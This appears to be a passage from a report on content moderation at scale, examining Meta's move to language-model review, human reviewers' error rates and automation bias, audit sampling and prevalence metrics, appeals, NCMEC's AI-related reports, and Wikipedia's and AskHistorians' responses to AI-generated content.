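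The change has moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% by the end of 2026, but only for some types of content. The Financial Times also reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models are better. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), staff complained that the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta rejects.

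Meta trained the models on its reviewers' past decisions, so the models may have learned the reviewers' mistakes too. As people make fewer decisions, the models will also have fewer examples of new slang and new kinds of fakes to learn from. Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for one model may not hold for the other.

### What Meta's figures measure

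Meta published several results in March. It later added a comparison with human reviewers, which appears in the last row:

| Meta's result | What it measures | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | Extra attempts to steal login details that the system found | How many still succeeded, and how many honest users it stopped |
| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Complaints | Fakes that nobody reported, and impersonation of ordinary people |
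| Twice as much sexual solicitation found, with over 60% fewer mistakes | An early test against review teams in one category | The original error rate and the size of the test |
| 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | What users saw in a broader test | The other 93% of views, which remained |
| Covers languages spoken by 98% of people online | The languages that the system can handle | How accurate it is in each |
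| 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found | Average performance in tests | Results by language, type of content and severity |

The last row is the most relevant to the whole plan. Both of its figures are relative. If people make ten mistakes in every 100 removals, 13% fewer means the models would make 8.7. If people find 70 of every 100 violations, 10% more means the models would find 77 and miss 23. In its statement, Meta doesn't give the underlying rates or say who judged which decisions were right.

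An average can also improve while some users get worse decisions. Suppose 90% of removals are in English and people are wrong about 10% of removals in every language. If models are wrong about 8% in English and 15% in other languages, they are wrong about 8.7% overall, which is 13% fewer mistakes than people make. But speakers of other languages would suffer 50% more wrongful removals.

The comparison also doesn't show that models should replace people. The model in the learning-to-defer example also makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers, but sending reviewers the slang prevents another 23 mistakes. To show that models should replace people, Meta would need to compare its models alone with a good combination of models and people.

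### What Meta's staff say

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change was "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The models often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. Users find it harder to get those mistakes corrected, and staff sometimes look for a team that no longer exists. The remaining groups are "skeleton teams". Accounts of the cuts differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams still have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, denied any political bias and noted that users can appeal.

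These accounts come from unnamed employees and can't establish how common the mistakes are. They do suggest where to look for them, and they are compatible with Meta's averages, as the example with two language groups shows. The bdnews24.com article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise is worrying, but it could partly reflect more people knowing about the group, and it doesn't show that models made the decisions or that the decisions were wrong.

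Meta's published figures show no large overall drop in the accuracy of its removals through June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These are again global averages, and they end five months before the Guardian's report, so they don't measure the effect of later cuts.

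A tired reviewer might get 50 cases wrong in a day, but a fault in software that handles every case can affect millions of people before anyone notices. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of acceptable posts that Meta wrongly acted on. Meta hasn't said whether a language model was involved. A company that has dismissed most of its reviewers would struggle to bring people back quickly to deal with such a failure.

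### The Oversight Board's view

The Oversight Board welcomed the March plan with reservations. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) hoped that better models would remove acceptable speech less often, explain decisions more clearly, and find violations on a scale that people can't manage. They also expected benefits for reviewers, who would see less of the worst material, and for speakers of languages that Meta has served badly.

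The co-chairs worried mainly about sarcasm, humour and coded language, along with bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises. They asked for regular audits of how the models perform in real use, and for people's findings to be used in training. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would address the staff's complaint much more directly than a global average. In a war, for instance, a model might remove the only footage of an attack because the footage looks like a celebration of violence, and a small number of such errors would hardly change the average.

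The Oversight Board is now studying this question. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, says the Board's research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board has asked the public how to test such systems and how they should route cases and escalate them to people. Its report will offer guidance to the whole industry, but because the access is confidential, outsiders may still not get the error rates by language they need to check Meta's claims.

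## Measuring what reviewers and filters miss

Measuring an error rate requires correct answers, which usually come from human reviewers. Operators also use reviewers' decisions to train the classifier, calibrate its scores and judge whether a model does better than people. If reviewers miss a third of violations, the error rates, scores and comparisons will be wrong too. An operator should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before testing its filters.

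### Twenty doctors and 18 drafts

In a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to check, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and advice about a stomach bug for a child who showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

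When 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, at least 13 missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only five properly handled a case involving a sick child, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% of doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

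These figures also imply that at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so a clinic can't treat an edited draft as a checked one. A lower catch rate also weakens the case for holding drafts. If one draft in 100 is harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, the harm has to be about 200 times as bad as the delay to justify a hold. If they catch only a third, it has to be about 300 times as bad.

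The experiment was small, and its replies didn't go to real patients. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell how many mistakes they would have made in replies they wrote themselves. Doctors in real clinics seem more selective about using drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. But four faulty drafts in 18 is probably a higher rate than doctors would see in a clinic, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

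Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Omissions are harder to spot than garbled words because the reader has to notice that something is absent, and the two most dangerous drafts in the doctors' experiment failed by omission. A short list of what a safe reply must contain, such as when to seek urgent care, would probably help reviewers more than an instruction to read carefully.

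### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, seen in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. A content reviewer could pass a threat in a paragraph that the software didn't highlight, or remove a harmless joke because the software scored it "94% hate speech".

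Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what makes the bias worse. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to each check ten figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

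Having to supply the correct figure made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues had measured people's attitudes to AI in a separate survey a week earlier. Those attitudes were the best predictor of accuracy, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

Many review tools make it easier to approve a post than to remove it. If approving takes one click but removing means choosing a rule and typing a reason, a tired reviewer has an incentive to approve. An operator can ask for a short reason in both cases, or let software fill in the form after the reviewer has decided. Hiring only sceptics would be less sensible, since someone who distrusts every suggestion may also overrule good ones.

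The people in this experiment were online workers with no stake in the answers. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without reliably preventing it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. But the doctors were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed most of the errors.

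### Why people miss rare violations

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove this effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

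People miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they usually see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and need more evidence before reporting a target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who has adjusted this way can look both fast and careful.

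This weakens the case for a low score threshold. At the looser of the two settings described earlier, 8.3% of flags are violations, compared with 27% at the stricter one. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the violations in the looser queue but only 10% in the stricter one. They would then catch 7,200 violations a day at the looser setting and 6,750 at the stricter one. That is a difference of 450, down from 1,500 if reviewers missed none, and each extra violation would take about 181 reviews to find instead of 54.

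Most of these experiments used X-ray images or letters on a screen, so the exact rates won't carry over to moderation. The effect is probably stronger when the violation is a small detail, such as a gun in the corner of a photograph or one threatening line in a long chat, than when it is hard to overlook, such as a nude picture that fills the screen.

### Speed, fatigue and disagreement

Time pressure adds to automation bias. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed an AI system's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. A quota of 60 cases an hour therefore limits how much a reviewer can read and also makes the reviewer more likely to accept the software's suggestion.

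The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. Biro and colleagues suggest that overwork and mental fatigue may have made the doctors less diligent, but 18 drafts are too few to show how accuracy changes over an eight-hour shift. An operator can measure this change from its own records by comparing error rates on similar cases in the first and last hours of a shift.

Reviewers also disagree with one another, and the usual measure hides how much. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 items. Each flags 20, and they have ten of those in common. They agree on 980 items, or 98%, but mostly because both passed the same harmless content. Of the 30 items that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only ten. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

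kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 2% of items at random would agree about 96.1% of the time, so kappa here is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. If every flag was right and the two worked independently, there were about 40 violations (20 × 20 ÷ 10). Together they found 30, so about ten got past both of them. The true number is probably higher, because a violation that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

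Reviewers can disagree because a rule is unclear, not just because someone was careless. If two good reviewers keep disagreeing about satire, the rule is unclear, and a third vote will settle each case without fixing it.

### What improves detection

Supervisors can measure reviewers well by planting test cases with known answers in the queue. If a reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted violations, their true miss rate is probably between 21% and 40%. The tests have to resemble current real cases, since reviewers soon learn to recognise last year's examples.

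The evidence that planting cases makes people more alert is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planting enough cases to change what reviewers expect would also take a lot of work. To raise the share of violations in the looser queue from 8.3% to 20%, an operator would need about 16,000 planted cases a day, which would add 266 hours of work.

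Short bursts are more practical. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was brief runs in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. A team could start each shift with a 20-case run of this kind. False alarms also rose in the study, so the team should watch for more wrongful removals.

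Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. The case for this is mostly indirect. It removes a suggestion that reviewers might otherwise rely on, and it gives the operator a record of how often the person and the model are each right independently. It takes longer, and it is awkward when the model's output is what is being reviewed. A doctor could still read the patient's message and note how urgent it is before opening the draft, which might have been enough in the case of the child with ketoacidosis.

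Double review depends heavily on how the operator combines the answers. The table assumes that reviewers work independently and that each wrongly flags 5% of acceptable items. The middle columns compare reviewers who miss 30% of violations with reviewers who miss two-thirds, as the doctors did:

| Who decides | Missed, if each person misses 30% | Missed, if each person misses 67% | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
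| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 30% | 67% | 5% |
| Either of two can object | 9% | 44% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 74% | 0.7% |
| Any of three can object | 3% | 30% | 14% |

A majority vote increases misses when most individual reviewers miss the violation. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more judgements generally reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them. For severe and subtle harms, it is better to let a single objection stop the item, as the raters of Pinterest's product pictures do, and then have someone check the objections.

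Real reviewers are less independent than the table assumes, especially when they see the same AI suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have seen the same machine-made labels, their agreement can make those labels look better than they are. The second reviewer should see neither the model's verdict nor the first reviewer's.

The evidence for lower quotas is weak. Forced slowing did not help Wolfe's searchers, who may have had enough time already and stopped looking too soon. But a reviewer with 60 seconds for a ten-minute video can't do the job at all. An operator should set quotas by the length of the material, and test a lower quota on some of the team before paying for it everywhere. Going from 60 to 90 seconds a case would raise the basic staff for the looser setting from 424 to 636.

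### Harm to moderators

Looking at violent or abusive material all day can harm reviewers' mental health as well as their accuracy. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't show how many moderators become ill, or whether a particular team's safeguards work. To find out, researchers would have to follow moderators over several years and compare them with people in similar jobs who don't see such material.

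The surest way to reduce reviewers' exposure is to show them less of the material, though counselling may help them cope. EFF is wary of automated moderation but accepts that it could relieve the psychological load on badly paid moderators. Matching known images by their hashes, grouping near-duplicates and automatically blocking unambiguous abuse all reduce the amount of material people have to view.

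Removing cases from a reviewer's queue doesn't always reduce their exposure to disturbing material, and can increase it. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 cases a day, 30 of them graphic. If a model takes over 200 harmless cases and the operator refills the queue back to 300 with the same mix as the remaining 100, the reviewer will see 90 graphic cases a day. Operators should therefore track how many minutes of disturbing material each reviewer sees, as well as how many cases they handle.

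For material that people still have to see, software can mute the sound, remove the colour or blur images until the reviewer chooses to look. Each of these could hide an important detail, so it is worth using test cases to check that accuracy doesn't fall. The test cases should not add to reviewers' exposure to disturbing material, and a supervisor can measure most lapses of attention with mild violations rather than graphic ones such as footage of a killing.

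### What no person saw

Even accurate reviewers can't catch violations that the classifier doesn't send them. At the looser setting, reviewers see 108,900 of the 10 million daily outputs. Their decisions give a good estimate of precision but don't cover the 1,000 violations that the classifier passed. If the operator calculated recall from these labels alone, it would get 100%, because the classifier flagged every violation the operator knows about.

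Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling, and retraining makes it worse. Suppose drug dealers adopt a new code word, and the classifier scores posts that use it at 0.01. Nobody reviews those posts, so the training data never includes them as violations. Each round of retraining improves the classifier on violations it already catches, but not on posts with the code word.

An audit sample corrects this. The operator draws items at random, whether or not software flagged them, and has people review them. The limitation is that random samples contain very few violations. If a share *p* of unflagged items break the rule, the chance that *n* random items contain none is

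(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 3,000, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So if reviewers check 3,000 unflagged items and find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. (For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.)

That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the 9.9 million outputs that nobody flagged. A rate of 0.1% would mean 9,900 missed violations a day. The table shows how little a clean sample rules out:

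| Violations missed each day | Classifier's recall | Chance of finding none in 3,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 64% | 22% |
| 9,900 | 48% | 5% |

An operator with a clean sample therefore can't tell a classifier that catches nine violations in ten from one that catches half. Reviewing the sample also takes 50 hours, at one minute for each of 3,000 items. Repeating it every day for a month gives 90,000 items. If the classifier misses 1,000 violations a day, reviewers should find about nine over the month, which would put the estimate of daily misses between about 450 and 1,900. That is precise enough to be useful, but it would come too late to catch a craze that lasted a week.

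### When the auditors make mistakes

Reviewers are also most likely to miss violations during audits, because so few of the items break the rule. In this example, only about one unflagged item in 10,000 does, far fewer than in the search experiments. If auditors miss 30% of the violations they see, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 14,000 missed violations a day instead of 9,900. Planted cases are especially useful in audits because the share that auditors miss shows how far to adjust the estimate.

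Wrongly flagging acceptable items distorts an audit even more. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out the arithmetic for Pinterest. If the true rate is θ, a labeller who recognises a share *r* of violations and wrongly labels a share *f* of acceptable items will report a rate of

*r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

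If θ is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the reported rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. An operator that knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *r* − *f*. In a small audit, it is simpler to have two more people check every reported violation, since there will be only a handful.

### Sampling more where violations are likelier

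An operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing risky items more often and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the 1,000 missed violations fall into two groups, and reviewers can check 3,000 items:

| Unflagged outputs | Number | Violations | Items reviewed | Violations expected in the sample | Outputs that each reviewed item represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
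| Scores just below the threshold | 100,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 12 | 50 |
| All lower scores | 9,800,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 9,800 |

A plain random sample of 3,000 items would contain 0.3 violations on average, while this one contains 12. The operator multiplies the 12 by 50 to get the total for the higher-scoring group, which gives the correct 600. Without this step, called reweighting, 12 violations in 3,000 items would look like a rate of 0.4%, or about 40,000 misses a day.

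But the operator now knows less about the items with low scores. Finding no violations in 1,000 of them only limits the misses there to about 29,000 a day. These misses are violations the classifier fails to recognize, such as those using the new code word. It is therefore wise to keep part of the sample purely random and to choose some risky items by signals other than the classifier's score, such as user reports.

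Pinterest weights its daily sample by both reach and risk. In simplified form, each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.2 is about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.1. The small constant ensures that items with a score near zero can still be sampled. In three policy areas, this weighting put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone.

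Risk can also get too much weight. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score unchanged narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the range nearly three times as wide as it was with the unchanged score. A few low-scoring violations then counted for so much that the estimate varied widely. When they made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed right on average and only became less precise. This is a major advantage over counting flags, where a worse classifier makes the problem look smaller.

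Pinterest has a language model label most of the sample, which makes daily estimates from 10,000 to 100,000 items affordable and spares people most of the exposure. Staff check a random part of the model's labels, and Pinterest adopts a measure only if the model's results are close enough to the majority verdict of three people. This division of labour is sound for measuring a trend but less suited to finding a new kind of harm, because the labelling model may miss what the classifier missed.

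Weighting an audit by views gives almost no weight to private chats and pictures with one viewer, just as it does in a review queue. Random audits are also difficult for AI services because staff would have to read private chats that gave no reason for suspicion. A service could ask users to volunteer their chats, but people who are planning harm are unlikely to agree. To protect users' privacy, the service may have to accept more uncertainty in its detection rates, and it should say so when it publishes them.

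### Detection rates and prevalence

Platforms used to emphasise the share of removed content that their own systems had found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) put this share above 97% for hate speech and conceded that the figure doesn't show what the company is missing. If software finds 97 posts, users report three and nobody notices another 900, the share is still 97%.

Prevalence is a better measure because it comes from random samples. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines it as the estimated share of all views that went to violating content. A second person may check a label, and a third may break ties. For rare violations, Meta finds too few examples to give an estimate and publishes only an upper limit, so a small change in that limit may not reflect a real change in prevalence. The samples cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but not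 private messages.

Prevalence also gives every view the same weight, however harmful the content. A video of a murder and a mildly graphic photograph count the same if each gets 1,000 views.

A change in measurement method can look like a change in the content. In March 2026 Meta said that it had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook that Meta credits to its language models. The models may well have caused the fall, but to show that the new method didn't contribute to it, Meta would have to label the same sample by both methods. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, the figures will not include violations that both miss. Measured prevalence can still rise. In the same period, Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%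 of views, which it attributed to real-world events.

### Why "less than 0.1%" says little

Meta's figure of less than 0.1% for wrongful removals is, as noted earlier, a share of all content produced. It is the product of two others:

share of all content wrongly removed = share removed × share of removals that are wrong

Meta removed less than 1% of content in the third quarter of 2025. So even if every single removal had been a mistake, it could have said that it wrongly removed less than 1% of content. Very different systems can all arrive at 0.1%:

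| Share of content removed | Share of removals that are wrong | Share of all content wrongly removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

A platform can also reduce its number of mistaken removals without making better decisions. If it removes half as much content and is wrong at the same rate, the number halves. Social Media Today raised this objection to Meta's claim of fewer mistakes. By Meta's own precision figures, about one removal in ten is wrong.

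Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that this estimate comes from samples of content that the company acted on, with the same provision for second and third opinions. This is the right method, though Meta's own labellers decide what counts as correct, and the samples cover most, but not all, types of enforcement. Precision also doesn't account for harmful posts that stayed up, so a platform could raise it by removing only the most blatant violations, which is why readers need to see prevalence as well.

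As with Meta's comparison of models and people, results for one group may be much worse than the average. EFF cites leaked documents in which Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the tools' deletions of Arabic content were wrong, not that they deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. If these deletions made up 1% of all removals, and 9.3% of the rest were wrong, the overall error rate would still be only about 10%.

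### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals make moderation look much less accurate. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. This reversal rate can differ from the error rate across all decisions, because users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, of which 100 are mistakes. If 60 of the wronged users and 90 of the others appeal, the platform should reverse 60 of 150 appeals, or 40%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

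The reversal rate can also understate mistakes, since a platform that rejects nearly every appeal unread will have a very low rate. Independent decisions are a partial check on this. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes at the centre, which is certified under EU law to settle them. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. The rate was 52% for content platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

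These cases are even less typical than internal appeals, since few people take a dispute that far. Hate speech made up about two-thirds of the reviewed decisions on content left up, and the centre sided with the complainant in 70% of those hate speech cases. Campaign groups that know the rules well may have brought many of them. The result is strong evidence that platforms leave up a good deal of hate speech that their own rules forbid, but it doesn't show what share of hateful posts they miss.

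Most of the centre's decisions involved no review. In 7,378 of about 10,300 cases (72%), the platform did not supply the content, so the centre found for the user by default. These defaults should not be counted as platform mistakes, because the centre never saw the posts. Including them would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Material was missing most often in disputes about suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but got enough material to review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Platforms may have handed over the cases they were most confident of winning, so the error rate for the other suspensions could be much higher. Nobody outside the platforms can check without the content.

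## Responding when volume outgrows the review team

A review queue can double without the amount of harm doubling. Users may be generating more content overall or more harmful content in particular, or companies may be sending more reports about the same files. An organisation should find out which is happening before it responds, because hiring people to review duplicates wastes money.

### AI-related reports to NCMEC

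US companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to NCMEC. The number of reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The last increase is 22-fold, but most of the 2025 reports did not concern generated images:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports (rounded) |
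| --- | --- |
| Amazon's reports, with no information that anyone could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
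| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000 |

Amazon scanned its AI training data and reported apparent matches with known abuse images. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately set a threshold that produced "a high percentage of false positives". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames much of the public confusion on a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies tick both for newly generated pictures and for old photographs in training data.

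Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC could not check them or group the duplicates. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon would not have the information needed to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Spending one minute on each of the 1.1 million reports would occupy about 14 full-time staff for a year.

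Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, six times the total for 2024. About 182,000 involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. That is nearly three times as many as all AI-related reports in 2024, so harmful use almost certainly grew. But NCMEC gives no similar breakdown for 2024, and better detection may explain part of the rise. OpenAI made about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*.

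Companies can also fail to label generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000.

Duplicates are a separate source of work. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 55.7 million images and videos in companies' reports that year, of which 21.2 million (38%) were unique. Hash matching reduces the number of copies NCMEC's staff have to view. NCMEC also escalated about 53,000 urgent reports, or one in 400. The main danger of too many poor reports is that urgent ones take longer to find.

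### When no employee has opened the file

A company with too few reviewers can save time by reporting files automatically, but this may make more work for the police. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), for example, Google's software matched a man's email attachments with images that its employees had previously classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments before a police officer viewed them without a warrant.

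The court held that the officer needed a warrant. Where this rule applies, neither police nor NCMEC can open a reported file without one unless the platform viewed it first, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details police need to apply for one, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*.

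Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed. In January 2026 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed police to watch a 16-second Snapchat video without one. It reasoned that the match with a known file gave them "virtual certainty" about the contents, according to Wallentine's *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?* In March a federal appeals court required a warrant for files in a private Google Drive account, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026). A Google employee had viewed 31 of the files, but police still could not open the others without a warrant. The defendant in the Wisconsin case has asked the US Supreme Court to hear an appeal. Wallentine, a retired police chief, advises officers to get a warrant anyway.

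These cases all involved matches with known images. A newly generated picture usually has no match, and a classifier's score is much less certain than a match, so the Wisconsin court's reasoning may not cover new AI images. A company that can view only some of the files it reports should start with the new ones, because a minute of its reviewer's time could save police a week, although another person then has to see the image.

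### Wikipedia and AskHistorians

Deleting a Wikipedia page normally requires a seven-day discussion, even if the page took only a minute to generate. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete some unreviewed AI pages immediately. The reason, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, was that fast generation is "problematic if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

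A Wikipedia page qualifies for speedy deletion if it contains words that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. It also qualifies if its citations are invented or irrelevant. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article.

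An administrator can check for either sign without knowing the subject. Both suggest that the person who submitted the page never read it, so the rule effectively makes submitters do the first review. But a submitter can delete the chatbot's greeting and leave the errors. Invented citations are harder to hide, since the submitter would have to find real ones.

Deleting pages because an AI detector flagged them would be much riskier. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set detectors to wrongly flag about 1% of pages. The detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English pages from August 2024. At those rates, people could have written about a fifth of the flagged pages.

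Wikipedia has since become stricter. In March 2026 the English edition banned most use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, if an editor has a history of AI use, others may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check it, including whether the sources support it. This loses some good edits, but volunteers no longer have to prove each bad one wrong.

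Moderators of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, used to judge only whether an answer showed expertise. Gilbert (2026), one of the moderators, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that they now also have to judge whether a person wrote it. Gilbert gives no figures for the community's workload but cites an estimate that only about 5% of Reddit's content is AI-generated.

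Even a small share of AI-generated answers can add a lot of work, because moderators have to consider whether each answer is AI-generated. If they spend five minutes on each of 100 answers and checking for AI adds two minutes per answer, their work rises by 40%, even if only five of the answers are AI-generated.

Gilbert says the moderators have also banned real people as bots, and that some of those they wrongly flagged have left the community despite an appeals system. Users accuse one another too. The accused are often people who are still learning English or have disabilities, and one was a famous historian. Losing many experts this way would harm a community that depends on them.

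### If flags double every year

Suppose the number of flags doubles each year, staff grow by 10% and the time per review falls by 20%. Capacity then grows by a factor of 1.1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.375, or 37.5% a year. If the team can review every flag at the start, the share it can review after *t* years is

(1.375 / 2)ᵗ = 0.6875ᵗ

The table starts from the looser threshold used in earlier examples:

| Year | Flags a day | Reviews a day | Share reviewed | Left unreviewed each day |
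| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 108,900 | 108,900 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 217,800 | 149,700 | 69% | 68,100 |
| 2 | 435,600 | 205,900 | 47% | 229,700 |
| 3 | 871,200 | 283,100 | 32% | 588,100 |

These figures hold only if reviewers are never idle. A real team needs spare time to keep waits short, so it would fall behind sooner. The assumed gain in speed is also optimistic, because it would cut a 60-second review to 31 seconds in three years. If reviews keep taking 60 seconds, the team can cover only 55% of flags after one year and 30% after two.

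### What could close the gap

Keeping up by hiring alone would require 60% more staff every year, even with the faster reviews. A team of 400 would have to grow to 1,024 after two years, instead of the planned 484. The extra hiring may be justified if the additional flags are threats or intimate images that need human judgement, but not if they are mostly duplicates.

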